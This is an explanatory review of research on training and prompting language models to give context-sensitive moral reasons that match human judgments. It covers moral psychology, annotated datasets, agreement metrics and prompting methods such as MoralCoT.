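# Training Language Models to Give Context-Sensitive Moral Reasons That Match Human Intuitions

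## What a moral rationale is and what it should match

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. If a user asks it whether some act is wrong, it can return a short answer, a reason, or both. Most research on models' moral judgments has dealt with the short answer. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* that even benchmarks built to test moral reasoning mostly count how often the model's answer matches the one people gave. A smaller body of work also trains and tests models on their reasons, which should fit the particular situation and resemble the reasons people would offer.

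One small case, invented here as an illustration, can carry most of the terms. A man takes a ladder from his neighbour's shed without asking. A dataset might store two versions of the story like this:

| | Emergency | Earlier refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Action | He takes the neighbour's ladder without asking | He takes the neighbour's ladder without asking |
| Context | A child is hanging from an upstairs window and the neighbour is out | He wants to clean his gutters; he asked yesterday and the neighbour said no |
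| Verdict | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Reason | The child could have fallen, and the neighbour would surely have agreed | It is her ladder and she had already refused |

The verdict is the short form of the moral judgment, usually called a label in datasets. Context means the facts about the situation that can change the verdict on an action, such as the refusal but not the colour of the ladder. A moral rationale is the stated reason for a verdict. It can be a written sentence, a choice from a list of categories, or words highlighted in the story. An annotated rationale is one that a person supplies and the dataset keeps with the case.

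Most people would probably start from the view that borrowing without asking is wrong. The emergency overturns that judgment, and the refusal strengthens it. Philosophers call a judgment that further facts can shift in this way defeasible. The sentence "you should ask before you borrow things" is broadly true in both versions, but it doesn't explain either verdict because it mentions neither the emergency nor the refusal. A context-sensitive rationale has to mention the fact that shifted the judgment.

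### Three aims that come apart

Someone who trains a model on records like these might want it to predict people's verdicts, to state reasons that people recognise as reasons for the verdict, or to state the reasons that actually produced its verdict, a property researchers call faithfulness. A model can succeed at any one of these and fail at another, though they are easy to confuse because a good answer would do all three.

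Machidon and colleagues report a case in which seven models and most human annotators reached the same verdict for different reasons. The task was to judge short exchanges in which one speaker names a duty and another offers an excuse. In one exchange, the duty is paying cash at a toll booth and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, so a score that counted only verdicts would show perfect agreement. But two of the three annotators marked the excuse as irrelevant, presumably because stealing the car doesn't change whether the driver owes the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

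Conversely, a model can give a reason that people recognise and still reach a different verdict from most of them. It might say that the ladder belongs to the neighbour and nobody asked her, which anyone would recognise as a consideration even in the emergency, and then conclude that the man acted wrongly.

A rationale can be unfaithful even when the verdict and the rationale both look right. Suppose every training record that contained the word "emergency" also carried the verdict "not wrong". A model could learn to return "not wrong" whenever the word appears, then add a fluent sentence about saving a life because similar sentences followed that verdict in the training data. Readers would accept its answer to the ladder case, but the model would also return "not wrong" for a man who took the ladder from beside his neighbour's emergency generator to clean his own gutters. Tests of faithfulness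 look for mismatches of this sort. If the model instead answered "not wrong, because the text contains the word 'emergency'", its rationale would be faithful, but readers would not recognise it as a moral reason.

### Where people's reasons come from

Much of moral psychology suggests that an annotator's rationale does not always record why she judged as she did, which complicates comparing a model's rationales with human ones.

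The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He defines a moral intuition as a judgment of good or bad that appears suddenly in consciousness, without awareness of having searched for or weighed evidence. Moral reasoning is the conscious, effortful process of working through information about people to reach a judgment. In his social intuitionist model, intuition usually causes the judgment, and reasoning comes afterwards, when someone needs to justify it to other people. Those people may change their minds, but mostly because the argument triggers a new intuition in them, or simply because a friend has taken a side.

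His opening example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately say it was wrong. They then cite dangers the story rules out, and many end by saying they cannot explain why it is wrong but know that it is. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding.

Another of Haidt's arguments applies more directly to datasets. Elliot Turiel and colleagues had found that people who condemned acts such as abortion or pornography also talked about harmful consequences, while people who did not condemn them generally cited none. Turiel's group took this to mean that the beliefs about harm led to the verdicts. Haidt replied that the correlation fits just as well with people reaching a verdict first and then adopting the belief to justify it. A dataset of verdicts paired with reasons contains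 the same kind of correlation, and adding more data of that kind will not show which came first.

The evidence for dumbfounding rested for almost two decades on one unpublished study of 30 people, as McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Just wrong?*. Edward Royzman and colleagues then found that people readily endorsed reasons based on harm or social norms when researchers offered them, and that dumbfounding effectively disappeared once those people were excluded. McHugh's group replied that this procedure had a false exclusion rate of 50%, and that some dumbfounding remained under better criteria, though perhaps less than early reports implied.

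Their own 2023 studies counted only participants who chose the option "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Across four stories, half of 42 Chinese students and 49% of 181 Indian participants chose it at least once. For individual stories, the Indian figure ranged from 11% to 26%, while 42% to 62% said they could give a valid reason. So most people who condemn an act do have some reason to offer. This fits Haidt's model, which predicts that people will usually find a justification. An experiment by Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund, quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, is more informative. It found that giving people a mental load increased dumbfounding but left their verdicts unchanged. If the reasons had produced the verdicts, we would expect the load to affect both.

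The main objection came from Pizarro and Bloom (2003). In *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, they accept that intuitions are fast and automatic, but argue that earlier reasoning shapes them. For example, someone angry at a student for missing an exam may quickly feel sympathy on learning of a death in the student's family, because they now understand the facts differently. People also shape their later reactions by choosing what to read and whom to listen to. Someone who has thought hard about stem cell research may respond to the topic automatically from then on. Pizarro and Bloom grant that deliberation may be rare, but argue that how often it happens is a poor guide to its importance.

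Haidt's model leaves some room for this. In it, private reasoning can change a verdict when sheer logic overrides a weak intuition, or when taking another person's point of view sets off a new one. He expected both to be uncommon. In *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum*, a 2004 reply to other critics, he denied that his model gives reasoning no role, and he listed the scope and nature of moral reasoning among the points open to legitimate dispute. Pizarro and Bloom concede that the model does not rule out the processes they describe, so the disagreement is mostly about how much reasoning matters.

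On either account, an annotated rationale may record a justification rather than a cause. Suppose Pizarro and Bloom are right, and an annotator's verdict on the ladder comes from reasoning she did years ago. She still writes her rationale after reaching the verdict, and it may not retrace that reasoning. Asking for a rationale may even change the verdict. Haidt cites experiments in which people who had to search for reasons for their attitudes temporarily changed those attitudes, and he suspects that interviews about moral dilemmas produce an unnaturally reasoned kind of judgment. An annotation form with a compulsory "why?" box may have a similar effect.

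Dual-process accounts, which McHugh and colleagues describe as influential over the past two decades, hold that intuition and deliberation operate under different conditions and lead to different kinds of moral judgment. In Joshua Greene's version, quick emotional responses tend to support rules such as "do not kill", and slower thought tends to support whatever brings the best outcome. If that is roughly right, some annotated rationales describe the thinking behind the verdict and others do not, and the data don't show which ones do. McHugh and colleagues suggest that the gap between rationale and actual thinking should be widest for acts that people learned to condemn without ever discussing why, such as taboo acts.

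### What moves people's verdicts, and what their reasons are about

People's moral verdicts depend on circumstances. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, give the example of a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do it for their own child. In a small survey of 132 people on 20 dilemmas, they changed one feature of a story at a time. Respondents became about 12 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option when the person at risk was someone close. Vivid descriptions of suffering added about 10 points, and spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule added about 8.

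People also make exceptions when following a rule would not serve its purpose. Asking before borrowing protects the owner's control over her things. In the emergency she would have said yes, so insisting on the rule would protect nothing. After she has refused, following the rule does protect her control. Machidon and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhijing Jin and others to make the point that predicting human judgments may require modelling such exceptions. Unlike a bare statement of the rule, a rationale that names the rule's purpose would cover both ladder stories. The smuggling case is harder to explain this way, because a drug law has the same purpose whoever's child is ill, so a model that matches people's judgments there has to match their partiality.

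Moral foundations theory deals with the content of moral intuitions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as sorting moral concerns into five domains: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Under the theory, care and fairness should be closer to each other than to the other three. The rival theory of dyadic morality holds that nearly all moral judgment is based on perceived harm. The evidence Yu and colleagues review falls somewhere between the two theories, because studies often find several dimensions but the dimensions correlate.

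This matters when comparing reasons, because the list of categories determines what can count as a match. Machidon and colleagues used neither theory and instead had annotators pick from ten principles in the tradition of the philosopher W. D. Ross, including promise-keeping, gratitude and respectfulness. "She had already refused" fits naturally under respectfulness. It might count as fairness under the five foundations, though awkwardly, and it would have to count as a harm to the neighbour under the harm account. Even if a model and a person gave the same sentence, whether their reasons matched could depend on how a coder classified it.

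Matching people's intuitions is a descriptive aim, and none of these theories establishes what is right. Haidt stresses that his claim is about how people make moral judgments, not how they ought to, and cites Jonathan Baron's work on the bad, sometimes disastrous, results of following intuition in public policy and public health. Machidon and colleagues likewise use their annotators' majority verdict as a practical point of comparison and do not claim it is moral truth. The dispute over Delphi, a 2021 model that predicts everyday moral judgments, was partly about this distinction between what people judge to be right and what is right.

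### How training and scoring work

Supervised fine-tuning further trains an existing model to reproduce example outputs. Given the ladder story, the model becomes more likely to produce the stored verdict and reason. The examples can come from people or from another model. Training a smaller or later model on another model's text is called distillation, and it passes on recurring patterns in the first model's reasons along with their content.

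In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying examples, a procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A verdict is easy to score because a program can check it against the label. A good reason can be worded in many ways, so researchers often score reasons with a model judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. In their basic form, all these methods work on the text of the reason, so they can make it more recognisable to people without making it more faithful.

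The simplest measure of success is label agreement, the share of cases in which the model and the human reference give the same verdict. It flatters a model when one verdict dominates the data. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both sides assigned labels independently at their usual rates. Suppose a person and a model each label 80% of cases "wrong". Then p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 84% of cases, kappa is only 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

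When annotators can pick several reasons for one case, Jaccard overlap measures how well two sets of reasons match. It is the number of reasons the sets share divided by the number of different reasons across both. If a person picks {harm, promise} and a model picks {harm, respect}, they share one of three reasons, so the overlap is 1/3. The measure ignores how similar two different reasons are, so the score would be the same if the model had picked "self-improvement" instead of "respect".

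People do not score especially well against each other on this measure. The annotators in the study by Machidon and colleagues agreed on 88% of verdicts, but the principles they chose overlapped by only 0.42 on everyday wrongs and 0.27 on excuses. A harmful act can also be disrespectful, dishonest and a breach of trust, and different people will mention different parts of that, so Machidon and colleagues do not attribute the low overlap to careless work. The study had only five annotators, with a broadly Central European background, so the exact figures may not hold for other people. Still, an overlap of 0.4 between a model and a person on everyday wrongs would be about the same as the overlap between these annotators.

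## Collecting human judgments with their reasons

Anyone building a dataset of moral judgments has to choose the cases, find people to judge them, and decide what form their reasons should take and what to keep when people disagree. The first large datasets were designed to capture verdicts or general norms. Datasets that attach a person's reason to a particular case came later and are much smaller.

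### Verdicts and norms came first

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset for testing whether models can predict widespread moral judgments. It has more than 130,000 examples covering justice, virtue, duty, well-being and commonsense morality. For the short commonsense cases, paid workers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator doesn't. Other workers then relabelled the examples, and the researchers discarded any on which agreement was low.

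Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases, which limits what the data can teach about context. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although they acknowledge that a firefighter might do it to save someone. Where the text mentions nothing unusual, they assume that nothing unusual happened. That is reasonable for a test that needs one right answer per question. But they also removed the cases where some facts favor an act and others count against it, which are probably the cases people disagree about most. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with similar categories, also excludes examples on which evaluators disagreed.

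One part of ETHICS comes close to recording reasons. One character makes a request, another offers an excuse, and the model has to predict whether people find the excuse reasonable. Someone asked to walk the dog might reply that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago, or that the neighbours don't walk theirs. But the excuse is part of the case being judged, and the dataset doesn't record why anyone accepted or rejected it.

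*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collects norms for 104,000 one-sentence situations taken from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Workers wrote between one and five rules of thumb for each situation, about 292,000 in all. Each rule is a single sentence that joins an action to a judgment, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". For the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include that it is unacceptable to injure a person, that people should not steal, and that it is OK to want revenge. These all bear on the case, but the list doesn't show how they combine into a verdict.

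The instructions also asked workers to write rules that were neither too vague nor too specific. For example, a rule about sharing your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother counted as too specific. This guidance makes the rules reusable across situations, but it discourages the detail that a context-sensitive rationale needs.

*Moral Stories* (2020) built on these norms. Workers wrote seven-sentence stories in which a character can get what they want by either following or breaking a norm, with a consequence for each choice. The instructions ruled out actions that introduce new information about the situation. Each story therefore compares two actions in the same situation, unlike the ladder example, where only the situation changes. A model trained on these stories can learn to tell a better action from a worse one, but the stories give it few direct examples of facts that reverse a moral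 judgment.

### The dispute over Delphi

Liwei Jiang and colleagues combined ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and two other datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank. They used it to train Delphi, the model they presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). A user could type in almost any situation, and Delphi would return a short judgment such as "It's bad".

Jiang's team called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected that the answer "you shouldn't" is a prescription, whatever the system's makers intended. They also argued that average opinion is no substitute for ethics, because people form and revise moral norms through debate and dissent, which an average leaves out. Someone describing a population's views would expect to find conflicting judgments, which a model that returns one verdict per situation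 cannot express.

Some of their complaints concern the data. Delphi's answer about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, "It's bad," is health advice, which the training data mixed with moral judgment. All the source datasets drew at least partly on Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population. In the datasets published with descriptions of their annotators, most annotators were white and lived in the United States. Jiang's team set the reference answers by asking three workers whether each model-generated judgment was plausible and taking the majority vote.

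Jiang and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the judgments mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of the United States in the 21st century. They also defended collecting judgments from the bottom up, because they considered it arbitrary and simplistic to apply an ethical theory to complex real-life situations. This is a fair defence of how they gathered the data, but it doesn't answer the objection about the output. Delphi output statements like "It's bad", which is a different claim from "most of the people we asked thought it was bad". A model could avoid much of the objection by outputting the second kind of claim, but only if its dataset kept the individual judgments.

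### Three ways to record a reason

An annotator can highlight the words that settled the case, choose categories from a fixed list, or write an explanation. For the version of the ladder story in which the neighbour had already refused, the three might look like this:

| Form | Example | Main cost | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | "the neighbour said no" | Training people to mark consistently | Which part of the story mattered | Why it mattered, and anything the story leaves unstated |
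| Category | Respectfulness | Designing the list and teaching people to apply it | The kind of concern, in a form that is easy to count | The particular fact, and concerns missing from the list |
| Free text | "It is her ladder and she had already refused" | Writing time, then checking | The fact and its link to the verdict | Easy comparison between people |

The emergency version is harder to highlight. Taking the ladder was fine partly because the neighbour would surely have agreed, which the story doesn't say. An annotator could mark the child at the window but not the consent she inferred. She could choose "care" from a list, but the same category would fit thousands of unrelated cases. Free text can include both the danger and the likely consent. However, two people will word them differently, so someone has to decide whether they gave the same reason.

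Researchers can combine the forms. In Social Chemistry 101, workers also labeled the written rules from fixed lists, choosing which moral foundations a rule involved and how many people would probably agree with it. Each answer about agreement is one worker's guess, which is much cheaper to collect than many people's own judgments but doesn't measure how much they disagree.

### Highlighted words in MFTCXplain

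*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) combines categories with highlighting in 3,000 tweets: 1,067 in Portuguese, 704 in English, 621 in Italian and 608 in Persian. Nearly half contain hate speech. Annotators first decided whether a tweet expressed any moral sentiment. If it did, they chose one to three categories from a list of ten, starting with the most prominent. The list splits each of the five moral foundations into a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm, because a tweet can condemn harm without expressing care. The annotators then highlighted the smallest stretch of text that conveyed each category. The guidelines discouraged highlighting the same words for more than one category.

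In this task, annotators identified the moral concern a tweet's writer expressed, whether or not the annotators shared it. They did not judge an act and explain their judgment. Their coding guide gives the example of a fan who vows to support a team whether it wins or loses 10–0. The tweet expresses loyalty without using the word. An annotator can highlight the vow, but highlighting it doesn't explain why such a vow counts as loyalty.

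Only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators, so the researchers could measure agreement only there. The two trained annotators largely agreed on the categories, with Cohen's kappa above 0.60 for all of them, including "non-moral", and above 0.80 for four. They differed noticeably on which words conveyed the category, with a Jaccard overlap between 0.55 and 0.63 for the words they highlighted. They had discussed their disagreements once, which raised these scores.

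Trager and colleagues then gave the same tasks to two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. They scored the labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of a model's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of correct labels it finds. Across languages and prompts, the models scored between 0.61 and 0.84 on hate speech but between 0.18 and 0.44 on moral categories. The scoring for moral categories was lenient, since a prediction counted as correct if it matched any category the annotator had chosen. The paper's abstract gives the moral category scores as below 0.35, but five of the 24 are higher, all in Italian.

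The rationale scores depend heavily on how one calculates them. On the Portuguese tweets, plain Jaccard overlap between model and human highlights ranged from 0.10 to 0.34, well below the overlap between the two annotators. Trager and colleagues also compared the model's highlight with each human highlight for the tweet and kept only the best match, which raises the score. The highest Portuguese score was then 0.57, but its closeness to human agreement is misleading because the human figures were not calculated this way. These models are now old, but the choice of measure will matter just as much for newer ones.

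### Free text in NormLens

*Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduces NormLens, a dataset of written explanations for about 2,200 situations. Each situation pairs an action with a photograph that supplies the context. For example, reading a book is fine on a sofa but wrong while driving. People had trouble inventing varied cases, so the researchers asked ChatGPT for actions that would be acceptable in one setting and wrong in another. They filtered its suggestions automatically and searched for matching photographs.

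Five workers judged each situation as wrong, okay or physically impossible, and explained their answers in their own words. Another worker then read each explanation and marked "I agree" or "I do not agree", and the researchers kept only the judgments marked "I agree". This check should remove judgments such as that reading while driving is okay because reading is always great. On average, about four and a half of the five judgments per situation remained.

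This is an easy way to remove careless answers, but it relies on one person's opinion. "I do not agree" could mean that the explanation makes no sense, or only that the reader would have reached a different verdict. The filter may therefore remove some sound minority views. It would be safer to ask separately whether the reason supports the verdict and whether the reader shares it.

NormLens retains a lot of disagreement between annotators. Han and colleagues made one set of the 934 situations on which annotators were unanimous and another of the 1,049 on which they were divided between two answers. On the divided set, a model's verdict counts as a match if any annotator gave it. In about 230 other situations, annotators used all three answers. The researchers left these out of the tests but released them with the rest, so others can study them.

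The human verdicts were also necessary. The automatic filters kept only situations that ChatGPT classed as wrong, yet people judged more than 70% of them okay or impossible. Some of that gap may come from the image search, since a photograph might not show the setting ChatGPT's verdict was based on. Either way, ChatGPT suggested useful cases for people to judge, but its own verdicts were unreliable. Machine-generated rationales need similar checking.

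Han and colleagues compared a model's explanation only with those from people who had given the same verdict, and kept the best match. GPT-4, which received written descriptions of the photographs, matched 74.7% of the unanimous verdicts, averaged over the three answers. Its explanations scored below 20 out of 100 on three measures of word overlap. These scores are hard to interpret because two good explanations of why nobody should read while driving can share very few words.

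### What people write about everyday verdicts

One experiment gives some idea of what people write when an open question asks them why. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. After a first verdict, most participants saw how Reddit users had divided, how certain each side was, or both. A control group saw neither. Everyone then gave a second verdict and could explain why they had changed their answer or kept it.

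Chen and colleagues analysed 2,744 explanations, from about 64% of responses. GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories, and one explanation could belong to several:

| What the explanation contained | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Moral conviction | 60% |
| Context, procedure or communication | 37% |
| Fairness, rights or responsibility | 35% |
| Harm, protection or emotional impact | 22% |
| Following the opinion of others | 13% |
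| Rejecting the opinion of others | 8% |
| No meaningful explanation | 8% |
| Personal experience | 4% |

The category in the top row also includes statements like "I'm sure about my answer", which express confidence without giving a reason, so the row doesn't show that most people appeal to moral principles.

The coding is also uncertain. An expert independently labelled 200 of the explanations, and the model's average F1 against those labels was 0.69. The model did well on explanations that followed or rejected other people's opinions. Its precision for moral conviction was only 0.46, so more than half of the explanations it put in that category did not belong there. Its recall for personal experience was 0.45, so it missed more than half of those explanations. Multiplying each reported share by precision and dividing by recall gives a rough correction. If the error rates in the sample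 hold for the whole set, moral conviction falls from an apparent majority to about 34%, and personal experience rises to about 7%, which is still uncommon. The estimate for personal experience is especially rough because the sample contains few explanations of that kind.

Seeing other people's opinions also affected the reasons participants gave. Among participants who kept their verdict and confidence unchanged, 43% of explanations in the control group mentioned fairness, rights or responsibility, compared with 30% to 36% in the groups that saw others' opinions. References to context fell from 45% to about 33%. Among people who saw how Reddit users had divided, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Anyone who wants independent judgments and reasons should therefore collect both before showing annotators what others think.

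Explanations were optional, and older participants were more likely to write one, while people who scored higher on a rational decision-making style were less likely to. Requiring an explanation would avoid this selection, but it might also push people to invent reasons they didn't have, as Haidt's account of moral reasoning would predict.

### Signs of a weak dataset

A reason such as "it's just wrong" repeats the verdict and includes no details of the case. Forbes and colleagues tried to prevent a similar problem by telling workers not to write rules that simply inverted one another. If a dataset has paired cases, like the two ladder stories, its builders can also catch reasons that fit both versions equally well.

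Majority votes can make people's reasons look more uniform than they are. Suppose three of five annotators call an act wrong, one because it caused harm, one because it broke a promise and one because it was disrespectful. The other two call it okay. The dataset stores "wrong" with one of the three reasons attached, and a model trained on it learns to treat a reason that only one in five annotators gave as the standard answer. Agreement figures for verdicts alone hide these differences, as Machidon and colleagues showed. Storing each person's verdict with their own reason takes little extra work once both have been collected.

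A model may also solve the cases from surface words, such as "emergency" in the earlier example of an unfaithful rationale. To counter this, Hendrycks and colleagues used pairs of cases that differ by a few words, such as a customer who gets too much change and either knowingly leaves or instantly returns it. They also filtered the test data to reduce misleading cues. Han and colleagues chose actions that are harmless in themselves, then tested models on the action without the photograph. GPT-4 scored 43.2% on the unanimous cases this way, compared with 74.7% when it was given descriptions of the photographs. Random guessing would score 33.3%, so most of its improvement over chance came from the context. The same test works on text. If a model still predicts most of the verdicts after the context is removed, the dataset doesn't test whether the model uses context.

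The annotator pool is often narrow. ETHICS and NormLens relied on English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. MFTCXplain covers four languages, but its five annotators were all graduate students, and overall they were more liberal and came from richer households than their national averages. Trager and colleagues collected details of the annotators' politics, religion and personality so that others could look for bias. Recruiting from more countries would help, though Talat and colleagues caution that demographic variety is an imperfect proxy for variety in moral views. Each group also needs more than one annotator. MFTCXplain had only one each for English, Italian and Persian, so a difference between those languages could come from the culture or from the individual. Differences between languages could also come from the tweets, since the Portuguese ones all date from the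 day Brazil's justice minister resigned in April 2020.

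## Prompting a model to reason before it judges

The easiest way to change the moral reasons a model gives is to change the prompt, the text it receives. This requires no training, but testing whether a new prompt helps still requires human judgments for comparison. The table shows the emergency version of the ladder story under four kinds of prompt. The answers are invented to illustrate what each prompt might produce when it works.

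| Prompt | Instruction after the story | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Answer "wrong" or "not wrong" | Not wrong |
| Reason, then verdict | Explain your reasoning, then answer | The child could have fallen, and the neighbour would surely have agreed. Not wrong |
| Value system and ethical theory | Judge the case by Schwartz's ten values, then by care ethics, then answer | Benevolence and security favour the rescue, and care ethics puts the child's need first. Not wrong |
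| Fixed questions | What rule did he break? What is the rule for? Who is worse off, and who is better off? Was it wrong? | He didn't ask first. Asking protects the neighbour's control over her things, but she would have agreed. She loses almost nothing and the child is safe. Not wrong |

A language model generates each word based on the text so far, so its reasons can affect its verdict only if it writes them first. Having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer is called chain-of-thought prompting.

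The prompts also differ in how much they steer the model. A plain request for a reason lets the model choose which considerations to raise. Schwartz's values are ten broad goals, such as benevolence, security and self-direction, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Care ethics gives priority to relationships and people's needs. Both frameworks are abstract, so the model still has to connect them to the ladder. The fixed questions direct it to particular facts, such as who loses what.

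### MoralCoT and exceptions to rules

An early version of the fixed-question prompt came from Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*. They wanted to predict when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. Their prompt, called MoralCoT, turns the idea that exceptions depend on a rule's purpose, and on what else is at stake, into a series of questions. The model answers them one at a time, and each answer becomes part of the text for the next:

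1. Does the action violate any rule?
2. What is the reason for the rule?
3. Who does the action affect?
4. Who will be worse off, and by how much?
5. Who will be better off, and by how much?
6. Do the benefits of breaking the rule outweigh the costs?
7. Taking all this into account, is it OK to break the rule?

Jin and colleagues tested the prompt on MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 short cases about three rules, which forbid cutting in line, interfering with someone else's property, and cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. The camp rule is invented, and its purpose is either to keep splashes off the children's art or to keep noise from distracting them. As in the two ladder stories, the rule stays the same and the facts change. For instance, 88% of participants thought a diabetic who urgently needs sugar could order without waiting in line, but fewer than 5% would let someone skip ahead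 because their flight leaves in three hours. The participants, who all lived in the United States, accepted an exception in 58 of the 148 cases.

The model was InstructGPT, a 2022 system from OpenAI. It scored an F1 of 53.9 out of 100 when asked directly for a verdict, and 64.5 with MoralCoT. An extended version of Delphi scored 58.3. MoralCoT raised InstructGPT's accuracy much less, from 64.4% to 66.1%, and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 60.8%.

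The two measures differ because the prompt mostly changed the kind of mistake InstructGPT made. I estimate from the reported error rates that it recognised about 6 of the 58 exceptions when asked directly and about 24 with MoralCoT. But the number of violations it allowed that people rejected also rose, from about one to about 17. F1 is higher when the two kinds of error are better balanced. I would count this as progress for context sensitivity, since a model that almost always applies the rule is hardly using the context, but the model doesn't agree with people much more often.

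The gain was also concentrated in the rule about cutting in line, where F1 rose from 42.4 to 62.1. It rose from 50.5 to 54.0 on cannonballing and from 70.0 to 70.7 on property, where always answering "no" scores 70.6. Jin and colleagues had too few cases to set some aside for developing the prompt, but they tried four wordings, and overall F1 varied by about five points among them.

They then looked at where InstructGPT went wrong. Of the subquestions they checked, it did worst on the one about a rule's purpose, with an F1 of 36.6 against 41.5 for random guessing. This is a serious weakness for a method built around the purpose of rules. They also had the model explain the verdicts it gave under the direct prompt. In 79% of cases it quoted the rule and mentioned none of the new facts. It also missed more than a third of the people affected, and in one case it called a girl disrespectful for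 going to the front of the line to say thank you. Because these explanations came from the direct prompt, they illustrate the problem MoralCoT was meant to fix but not how far it fixed it.

### Twelve open models on four datasets

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, ran a much larger comparison, testing 12 open models, most from 2024 or earlier, with 3 billion to 123 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

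For the prompts that name a value system and a theory, they paired four value systems with eight ethical theories:

- The value systems were moral foundations theory, Schwartz's values, Hofstede's cultural dimensions and Rokeach's value survey.
- The theories were deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics, rights ethics, contractarianism, ethical pluralism and pragmatic ethics.

The model judged each case as someone who holds the value system, then reconsidered its verdict in light of the theory. Schwartz's values with care ethics had the highest average accuracy of the 32 pairs, at 62.7%. Moral foundations theory with deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, scored 62.3%. Each pair's scores had a standard deviation of six or seven points, so the 0.4-point gap is weak evidence that the first pair is better.

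They also tried six reasoning strategies: working step by step, weighing harms and benefits, taking the perspective of each person affected, imagining variations on the case, tracing consequences, and reasoning from first principles. Reasoning from first principles, where the model breaks the case into basic facts and builds a conclusion from them, scored highest.

All 12 models then responded to the two winning prompts, to a plain request for a reason, and to a request for the verdict only. The table gives their average accuracy in percent, calculated from the published scores.

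| Dataset | What the model decides | Cases | Verdict only | Reason, then verdict | Schwartz and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | Whether a given value supports or opposes an action | 18,387 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral | Which of two actions to take in a dilemma | 582 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| MoralExceptQA | Whether breaking a rule is OK | 148 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
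| ETHICS, deontology part | Questions of duty, including whether an excuse is reasonable | 3,536 | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that asking for a reason adds 3.6 points over the verdict-only prompt, compared with 3.7 for Schwartz and care ethics and 7.3 for first principles. Simple averages of their scores give similar gains of 3.4, 3.7 and 7.1.

Naming a value system and an ethical theory helped about as much as simply asking for a reason, but on ETHICS it helped less. Eight of the 12 models did worse with Schwartz's values and care ethics than with the plain request for a reason, and four did worse than with no reasoning. Mistral-Nemo, a mid-sized model, scored 71.1% with the plain request and 64.1% with the named framework. The researchers suggest that models can over-apply abstract principles and neglect practical details. Their two printed examples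 don't illustrate this well, because the answers under the structured prompts match the reference choices. The ETHICS scores are better evidence that a framework can hurt performance.

The datasets measure somewhat different things. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model decides whether a value such as autonomy counts for or against an action, rather than judging the action itself. GPT-4 produced its original labels, which people then validated. On MoralExceptQA, the models' average score without reasoning was below the 60.8% they would get by always answering "no", so part of the nine-point gain from reasoning only brings them up to that level.

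First-principles prompting may also make a model object more readily, the opposite of MoralCoT's effect. With this prompt, the smallest model correctly identified more cases where a value opposed an action, but fewer where a value supported one.

### Does the prompt matter more than the model?

Prompt quality and model scale seem to matter about equally over the range of sizes that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, though they conclude that prompt quality matters more. With the verdict-only prompt, the five small models averaged 60.1% and the three large ones 66.9%. First-principles prompting raised the small models to 67.5%, about level with the large models when they gave no reasons. It also raised the large models to 73.5%, so most of the gap between small and large models remained.

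The paper is inconsistent about which models benefit most. According to the introduction, small and medium-sized models do, but according to the regression analysis, larger ones do. Gains from first-principles prompting averaged 7.4 points for small models, 7.0 for medium ones and 6.6 for large ones. Individual models varied far more, from 4.4 points for Olmo-32B to 11.0 for Olmo-7B. I don't think these results support either claim.

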